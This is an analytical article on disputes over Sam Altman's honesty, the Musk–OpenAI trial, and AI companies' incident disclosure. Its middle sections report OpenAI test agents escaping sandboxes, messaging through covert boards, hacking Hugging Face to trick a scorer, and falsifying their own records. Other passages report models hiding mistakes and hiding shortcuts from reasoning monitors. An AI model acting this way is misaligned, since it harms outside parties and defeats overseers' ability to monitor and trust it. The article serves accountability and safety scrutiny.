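The dispute over Toner's board seat was more personal. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She says Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board, when they were already discussing whether to fire him. McCauley testified about one such lie, in which Altman misled another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner. This charge is easier to test than most, because McCauley knows what she intended and the other director knows what Altman said.

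Sutskever confirmed in his evidence that he had written a document for the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining executives and pitting them against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the document ran to 52 pages and that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. Murati said she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". When a lawyer asked whether she had thought him honest by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always" after a long pause.

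Some of this evidence concerns management more than candour. In a September 2022 memo to Altman, Murati complained of "constant panic" and of trying to do everything at once, but a chaotic manager can still be truthful. Telling two executives opposite things does bear on candour, because at least one of them must end up with a false belief.

Both witnesses now run their own AI companies. However, Sutskever also testified that he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a great deal if his evidence damaged the company.

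The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported further allegations against Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei. They wrote that the memos amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The memos are evidence of what Altman's colleagues believed, and Amodei has since co-founded Anthropic, a direct competitor that he now leads.

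### Altman's financial interests

Six months before his dismissal, Altman testified about AI to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked him whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that his pay was enough for health insurance and that he had no equity in OpenAI.

OpenAI later stated on its website that Altman held no equity directly, but had an indirect interest through a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead. The fund had made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full-time. This is consistent with Altman's answer to senators if "equity" means shares in his own name. But his answer was incomplete because it did not mention the fund, through which he might gain from OpenAI's growth.

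His other investments are much larger. Documents at the trial showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI, CNA reports. Suppose a chief executive owns no shares in his company but has $500 million invested in one of its suppliers. If a contract with the company makes the supplier 10% more valuable, he gains $50 million. He can truthfully say that he has no equity in his company and still have a strong personal interest in what it buys.

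The important questions about such an interest are whether the people approving the contract knew about it and whether Altman took part in the decision. The interest alone does not show that the contract was bad for OpenAI. Altman testified that he generally recused himself where there might be a conflict. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright and had sent a note setting out his conflicts before the board updated its conflicts policy. OpenAI has publicly disclosed such an interest at least once. When it announced a partnership with Reddit in May 2024, it said that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and that its chief operating officer had led the deal, with approval from the independent directors.

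McCauley, however, said directors were concerned that Altman had not disclosed potential conflicts. She served on the board that dismissed him, while Taylor joined after his return, so their accounts cover different periods. Both could be right if Altman disclosed more to the second board than to the first.

The OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI set up in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, raises a similar problem. Toner said that Altman never told the board he owned the fund, even while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman was the legal owner until the spring of 2024, when a filing with the US securities regulator showed that control had passed to someone else. OpenAI said that it had put the fund in his name temporarily, to get started quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it.

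If OpenAI is right, Altman controlled the fund but did not stand to profit from it. The directors still had good reason to ask about it, since whoever controls a fund can decide which companies receive its money.

### The WilmerHale review

When Altman returned, OpenAI promised an independent review of what had happened. A committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. They looked at complaints about management and governance that had reached the old board, and at other issues they found during the review.

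WilmerHale concluded that the directors who dismissed Altman had accurately described their decision and reasons in their public statement, and had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that they had rushed, had not made a full inquiry and had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate" his removal. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his board seat.

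WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the board did not have to dismiss him, but it accepted that the board had been entitled to do so. The published summary therefore neither clears him of misleading the directors nor finds that he did. It attributes the dismissal to a breakdown in trust but does not describe what Altman said or did to cause that breakdown.

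WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. It did not rule out concerns about statements to the board, which were what Toner complained about. Her charge that Altman misinformed directors about safety processes is harder to reconcile with the finding on product safety, though a director can object to a misleading answer about safety without thinking any particular product is dangerous.

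Critics object to how OpenAI ran the review. It was an inquiry into Altman, and both members of the committee overseeing it had joined the board under the agreement that brought him back. The New Yorker found that the review never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew. The lack of disclosure shocked many current and former employees, according to a passage of the magazine's article quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Thezvi called the investigation "mostly fake" and said it had concentrated on narrow questions of possible criminality.

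That verdict goes further than the public evidence. Reviewing thirty thousand documents and conducting dozens of interviews is a substantial effort, but those totals do not show which questions the lawyers pursued. The secrecy also has an ordinary explanation. Boards favour law firm reviews partly because legal privilege protects the findings, and publishing them is generally not in a company's interest, as the lawyer Jason de Bretteville explained in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. But privilege better explains keeping a report confidential than having no report at all. Without a report, directors who join later have to rely on what colleagues remember.

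People disagree even about who heard the findings. Altman told The New Yorker he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received oral briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but the directors could settle the question by saying whether they were briefed.

When the review ended, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and added three directors from outside the company.

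### Altman's replies

Altman has usually answered the charges by admitting general faults and denying dishonesty. In April 2026, days after the New Yorker article appeared, someone threw a petrol bomb at his house. Altman responded to both in a blog post, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length. He called the article "incendiary" and himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". He wrote that he was not proud of "being conflict-averse", which had caused great pain for him and OpenAI, or of "handling myself badly" in the dispute with the old board. He also apologised to people he had hurt.

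Aversion to conflict could explain some of what Murati described, since a manager who dislikes arguments may tell each person what they want to hear. But the people who relied on contradictory assurances would be no better informed, whatever the motive. In the passages TheWrap quotes, Altman does not address whether he misled the directors about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or Toner.

A month later, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman in court whether he was an honest person, and Altman said, "I believe so." When Molo questioned the wording, Altman changed his answer to yes. Asked whether people he had done business with had repeatedly called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that." He repeatedly said he had not seen the testimony of former colleagues, including Murati, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

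Altman would not have needed a transcript to say whether he had told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model, although a witness may reasonably decline to comment on testimony he has not seen. He was more definite about his honesty in general, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

Achiam, who is still at OpenAI, testified that in his direct experience Altman had always been honest. This does not contradict Murati, who complained that Altman told different people different things, but it is useful evidence against the broader claim that he deceives everyone he works with. Outside the courtroom, OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's team of offering "character assassination" instead of evidence for its claims.

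In 2024, Altman also answered a charge about agreements that could cost departing employees their equity if they criticised OpenAI. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that the provision should never have been in any document. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he wrote.

### A verdict about dates

The trial was unlikely to produce a clear finding on whether Altman lies. According to Fortune (2026), Musk's November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, but he dropped the fraud claims shortly before jury selection, leaving two for trial. The fraud claims would have been the most direct test of honesty, because fraud generally requires proof that someone knowingly deceived the person suing. The remaining claims were that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Molo still told jurors that Altman's credibility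 was directly at issue, and that OpenAI could not win if they did not believe him.

OpenAI won anyway, because the nine jurors found on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The cutoff dates for his claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury decided that any harm to him had occurred before those dates. Jurors had to answer the verdict form's questions about timing first and skip the rest if the claims were late, so they decided nothing about Altman's honesty or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its conclusion.

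Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, The Decoder (2026) reported. He could not do so immediately because other parts of the lawsuit, mainly about competition law, were undecided. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ended. A Chinese-language legal analysis written after 10 August, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), found that the judge had not entered such a judgment and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In July she had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. Musk's company xAI has a separate appeal under way against OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets about data centres.

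Musk may find it hard to win an appeal of the verdict. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh said that appeals on such time limits are very rare because the rule is usually clear. Even if Musk won, he would have shown only that he sued in time. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust, and it could do that without ruling on most of what Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever said about Altman.

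## How did AI companies disclose their agents' break-ins?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies published accounts of the break-in, and outside investigators read the agents' own records, so it is easier to examine than the dispute between Altman and his old board, which rests largely on what people remember of private conversations.

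The dates that matter are when the agents broke in, when the company noticed, and when it told people outside. Only a delay after the company noticed can be concealment, and even that may have an innocent explanation.

### The Hugging Face timeline

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be sealed off from the outside world. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

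| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store. The store becomes an unauthorised message board. |
| 26 May | Agents gain unintended access to the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team sees some of the activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
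| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator control of the store. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the break-in public. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start shutting down the tests. |
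| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its own role public. |

Hugging Face revealed the break-in, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. Altman called it "a significant security incident" that day (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in only the day before. Its enquiry to Hugging Face on 17 July suggests that it did not know earlier, since a company hiding its part in an attack has little reason to approach the victim. The evidence on the break-in itself suggests that OpenAI failed to detect it for nine days, then disclosed its role promptly.

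### Earlier signs

OpenAI had known for longer that its agents were getting around their restrictions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post that accompanied the technical report, says that an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. The staff who responded to the alert of 27 June had also identified the board. At least two groups inside the company had the information, and neither got it to the leaders who needed it before the tests restarted.

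OpenAI's delay was one day counting from 20 July, 24 days counting from the alert of 27 June, and 57 days counting from 25 May, the date OpenAI later gave for discovering that its models were exchanging messages through the store. The two longer figures measure a different disclosure, because nobody had yet attacked Hugging Face. In May or June, OpenAI could have told outsiders that agents under test were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. It did tell JFrog, the maker of the store's software, about a weakness in that software on 6 July.

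OpenAI employees noticed warning signs, but the company as a whole did not act on them, so neither "concealment" nor "failure to detect" describes this well. It is a version of the problem of many hands. OpenAI attributes the advice of 27 June to its on-call response staff. The decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would have required OpenAI to name the person who let the test continue. Sabin (2026) concluded in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

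*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article of 29 September carried by DT Next, reported that two employees had also emailed top executives months before the attack. They said OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

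The newspaper saw the messages, so the employees almost certainly gave a warning. By the newspaper's account, executives read the concern and overruled it, which is arguably worse than ignoring it. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved.

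These emails weaken the excuse that a company cannot report incidents it has not noticed. In Dye's model, a company can gain by not running a test that it expects to fail. A company has a similar incentive to monitor its agents less closely, because it then has fewer incidents to report. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's executives reasoned this way, and they cited the release schedule as their motive. But leaders who decline to improve monitoring after a warning bear some responsibility for incidents the company later misses.

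### What the first accounts left out

In its post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had compromised Hugging Face and outlined how. It did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July or the activity in May, so a reader would have concluded that the trouble began in July. It also called its test environment "highly isolated", although its staff had found two weeks earlier that agents had taken control of part of it.

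Reuters soon reported that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for about a week. In the version The Straits Times published as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, an OpenAI spokeswoman said there were "several inaccuracies" in the reporting but did not respond when asked to describe them. The technical report later confirmed the main point but differed from the Reuters story on one date. Reuters' sources put the first contact between the companies on or around 20 July, while OpenAI puts it on 17 July. OpenAI may have had other errors in mind, but nobody could check its objection because it did not specify them.

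Updates followed on 28 and 29 July. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other online services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners directly. Fortune contrasted the seven-bullet-point update with the 23-page report that Hugging Face published at about the same time. Some difference is understandable, because OpenAI had more systems to search and was still investigating. Even so, Hugging Face, the victim, explained the attack in detail four weeks before OpenAI did.

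When Altman visited Congress that summer, reporters asked him whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems. "I mean there could be, yeah," he replied, according to The Free Press Journal. Asked whether the company was looking into those systems, he said "Thank you" and moved on. He answered the first question candidly and could have answered the second just as easily, since OpenAI's update of 28 July refers to a continuing review of "broader activity from our models".

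The 37-page technical report of 26 August omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It also contained no computer code, unlike Hugging Face's report, and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Leaving out the messages matters little, because the accompanying blog post quotes several such messages. The instructions matter more, because they would help outsiders judge whether the wording of the task encouraged the agents to cheat. OpenAI did not reply when Forlini asked about them.

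### METR's inquiry

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

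In July, OpenAI said that the agents broke in to obtain the test's solutions, and that "all evidence" suggested they were fixated on solving it. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not earned. Both are cheating, but tricking the scorer is more worrying for anyone who relies on test scores, because it undermines the means of checking answers. OpenAI might eventually have corrected its public explanation on its own, but METR's researchers had the time and the records to do it in August.

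The inquiry had several limits, most of which METR describes itself:

- OpenAI set the period for review as 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards in May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes were all outside the agreed scope.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. It allowed METR to publish only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others.
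- The researchers could not question the research model directly, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. They relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts and expected that some errors had slipped through.

The second limit is the most serious for accountability. METR could report what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI's leaders had responded well to the warnings, which is what a board or regulator would most want to know.

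Some of the criticism goes too far. Fortune reported complaints that METR and Redwood had only six days on site, but the original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they raised problems with the data, and on the last visit it gave them a much broader set of transcripts. METR believes its final data covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the incident, according to CNA. METR said that, apart from the removals marked in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Both could be right, because METR's assurance covers only the questions it was allowed to ask.

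METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Its researchers wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Incidents that outsiders found

In the month after OpenAI's August report, researchers and journalists revealed several more incidents. Reuters covered the first in a story that NDTV ran as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, and two others in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, published in The Straits Times. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three critics of OpenAI, lists attacks on government websites that The New York Times reported.

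| Incident | Who revealed it | When OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI had not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used a German-language wiki as a message board | Outside researchers, 4 September | Weeks earlier, according to Reuters' sources | The whole episode |
| Agents probed Hugging Face in May | OpenAI in part, in August; an outside researcher in more detail, in September | Unclear | Some of the probing, according to researchers |
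| Activity on RubyGems, a repository of software packages | Outside researchers | Not at first, according to Reuters' sources | Its agents' role, which it had not recognised |
| Activity on an Australian Medicare site and US agency websites | The New York Times, 23 and 25 September | Unclear | Unclear |

The wiki case is the most damaging for OpenAI because the company seems to have chosen to stay silent. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and her colleagues found the agents' activity on a dormant forum for German programmers while searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and then roughly 17,000 posts from the agents. In June a human moderator began deleting the agents' pages,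 and the agents made backup copies.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks before and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate more widely. OpenAI replied that it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Its denial did not address resistance from anyone else.

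The day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the wiki episode and gave two main explanations. It said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so did not belong in a report about it. This reasonably explains why that report left the activity out, but not why OpenAI didn't disclose it elsewhere. OpenAI also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. It said it was "past time" to define one, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

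The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that OpenAI was drawing a real distinction between the two incidents. The Hugging Face incident was a security breach with an obvious victim, whereas the wiki incident had looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But the article points out that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Under the code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. It is debatable whether thousands of unwanted posts on a neglected wiki count as serious.

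The May probing is more ambiguous. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence found no sign of a breach. OpenAI's August report describes an agent using someone else's Hugging Face credentials on 13 May to look for a file. Pusateri said that OpenAI had therefore disclosed the event, and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. The researchers thought his evidence went beyond OpenAI's description. OpenAI may simply have missed the rest.

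OpenAI's general defence is that it acted in good faith, worked with outside experts, notified the parties affected and published what it learned. The record largely supports this in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI searched months of past activity and published dates that reflect badly on itself. The defence is weaker for incidents that the public learned about from others, as Altman has partly conceded. Koch quotes him as saying of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

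### OpenAI's disclosure targets

On 16 September, OpenAI published six more incidents and rules for reporting future ones (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI revealed the incidents itself, and outsiders might never have found some of them. Financial Express lists the date OpenAI discovered each one, so readers can work out how long the company took to disclose it.

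| Behaviour | Discovered | Days until 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working together put files on public websites, despite instructions to keep them local | 16 April | 153 |
| Models exchanged messages through OpenAI's software store | 25 May | 114 |
| Models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user | 25 May | 114 |
| A model used a leaked access key, then invented earnings figures | 25 May | 114 |
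| Models in training left themselves instructions to hide mistakes | 9 July | 69 |
| A research model inserted unrelated instructions into its own summaries | 9 August | 38 |

OpenAI had already told the public about the software store in its Black Hat presentation, so the real delay in that case was 72 days. The uploads took place in October and January. The first went unnoticed for about seven months, and OpenAI then took nearly four more to disclose it. According to Financial Express, the company originally planned to collect several incidents and publish them together.

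Under OpenAI's new rules, any employee may flag a suspected incident, and safety and alignment teams put it on one of three tracks. The company aims to publish within 6 business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations go on a slower track with no comparable target. The 12-day target would be a large improvement, since even the quickest of the six incidents took about 27 business days. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standard.

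If the six days begin only when a team assigns a case to a track, an incident could wait for weeks before the count starts. A target that ran from the first internal report would be much harder to stretch. It would also have caught the problem in May and June, when employees had seen the behaviour but the right leaders had not heard about it.

The exceptions are also broad. OpenAI says the slower track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. That description fits the Hugging Face incident and probably those involving government websites. People outside OpenAI most need to know about incidents of this kind. Security, legal duties and agreements on responsible disclosure can also delay the details. Some delay is reasonable while a weakness remains unfixed. OpenAI may issue a short initial notice in the meantime, but the rules do not require one.

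An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but loses the argument can appeal to senior leadership. That helps if a cautious middle manager blocked disclosure, but if an executive blocked it, the appeal goes to the people who may want to keep the incident quiet.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's competitors have had similar incidents. According to The Decoder, METR said in July that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR itself had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. CNA reported on 10 September that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breaches by their agents since the Hugging Face attack. Later that month, The New York Times reported that agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google had attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge.

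If that is right, each of the three failed to detect its agents' conduct at first, just as OpenAI did. That doesn't mean they were equally prompt or slow afterwards, which depends on when each company found out. The New York Times also said OpenAI had the largest known number of troubling incidents, but a company that searches its records and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. Outsiders have also searched for incidents involving OpenAI more than for those involving the others since July. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a frequent critic, blamed the incidents partly on OpenAI's "very bad security" but added that other companies were not much better.

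Whom a company tells first also matters. If an agent under test sends a police force false information about a crime, the police need a warning sooner than the public needs a full report, and the company can send that warning privately before it finishes investigating. A company that followed OpenAI's new rules might still take a long time to publish an account, because a case involving an outside police force could go on the slower track.

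## How do AI companies compare in what they disclose?

Counts of known incidents are a poor way to compare companies because outsiders have looked hardest at OpenAI. Three research projects allow a fairer comparison because each assesses every company on the same questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities, counts the facts that developers publish about their main models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collects experts' grades for safety practices, including openness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scores the companies' written promises.

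The transparency index and the safety index have each appeared several times, so they also give some idea of the trend. The earlier safety scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and use the American grade-point scale, on which a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Change from 2024 | Safety index, summer 2025 | Safety index, summer 2026 |
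|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the safety index) | 41 | −6 | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 14 | New in 2025 | 1.23 | 0.65 |

### What the scores measure

The transparency index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics ranging from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers. Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025 they covered 13 developers and initially agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions. Each company then saw its draft scores and could correct them or publish more information, which raised the average by almost 10 points. But the final average was still only 41, down from 58 in 2024.

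Part of that fall comes from harder questions. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators for 2025 and kept only nine unchanged, so nobody can tell how much of Meta's drop reflects less openness and how much reflects a stricter test. Stanford University (2025) gives the same warning about the comparison. Participation is a better sign of retreat because it does not depend on the wording of the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic submitted one in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled its report themselves.

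IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly every question on the list, although companies often blame competition for their secrecy. IBM even published the cost of its Granite model, about $10 million. It probably has less to lose, since Granite is small and does not compete with the most capable models. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all finished in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain little from reaching the top.

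The main weakness of this method is that a company earns a point for publishing a fact, whether or not it is the one people most needed. The scores are also becoming dated, since they cover Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3, Llama 4 and Grok 3, all of which now have successors.

The safety index relies much more on judgement. Seven reviewers read evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. They grade each company in the domains they know best, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+. A single letter grade is only a rough guide, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the accompanying text.

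xAI's decline is too large to put down to rounding. It held fourth place in the winter edition, as Fortune (2025) reported, and fell to seventh of nine with an F. The institute had added an indicator on major safety incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok, its chatbot, to make sexual images of children. xAI had answered the previous survey but did not answer this one.

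The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has a stake in the subject because it campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing record things a company could decline to do without hiding anything: answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a statement, promoted by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence.

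Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI looked only at safety frameworks. They scored those of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

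The frameworks lost most marks for vagueness. Many companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", so readers cannot tell afterwards whether they kept the promise. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The study has no earlier edition with the same criteria, so scores cannot be compared over time, but it found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Its main limit is that it covers only written promises, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

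Anthropic came first in both the Future of Life Institute's safety index and SaferAI's study. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence to grade companies' safety frameworks, so the two results are not independent on that subject.

### Why a good score can hide an incident

One of the transparency index's indicators gives developers a point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results when they release the model. The maker of the file-tidying agent would earn the point if it reported the three deletions on the day the agent went on sale, but not if it reported them three weeks later, because people would already have been using the agent without the warning. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned this point in 2025. Google, Meta and xAI did not.

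Suppose the company earns the point and learns a month later that the agent has destroyed a customer's archive. If it tells nobody, its score stays the same, because the scorers look for documents and can't tell that a report is missing if they have never heard of the event.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index gave OpenAI a B- for information sharing, level with Google DeepMind and behind only Anthropic. They could not take into account four agent incidents that OpenAI had discovered but not made public when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. OpenAI disclosed those four incidents, along with two others, on 16 September.

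Even a known failure to report an incident might barely lower a company's overall score. Incident reporting is one of ten indicators in its domain, and there are six domains. If reviewers weighted everything equally, a drop from A to F on that indicator would lower the overall score by 4 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points.

The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute found when it looked for each company's commitments to tell governments about serious incidents or dangers.

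| Company | Commitment as of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A procedure for identifying serious incidents and reporting them within legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body, by its own survey answer |
| Google DeepMind | An aim to share information with authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
| Meta | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, "as appropriate" |
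| xAI | None found |

OpenAI's answer is surprising because the company had signed the European code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI may have meant that it had no policy beyond its legal duties, but it did not say so in its answer.

Under the same indicator, the institute lists the regular reports in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how hackers and propagandists misuse their models. These reports help other companies defend themselves, but they cover misuse by outsiders, so even many of them reveal little about how readily a company would report its own mistakes.

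### Lapses and admissions

How a company handles particular pieces of bad news is better evidence of its habits than its total score. Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic have each fallen short on disclosure at least once, and each has also published something unflattering about itself.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google said the first version was an experimental release. Users may have understood from that label to expect faults, but they were using the model without knowing what Google's safety tests had found.

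Google's best admission concerns an error that outsiders would probably never have discovered. Developers can watch for misconduct by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the penalty made misconduct harder to see. Google cited this to explain why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The error was easier to disclose because the results support Google's existing policy, but the figures are specific enough to help other developers avoid the same mistake.

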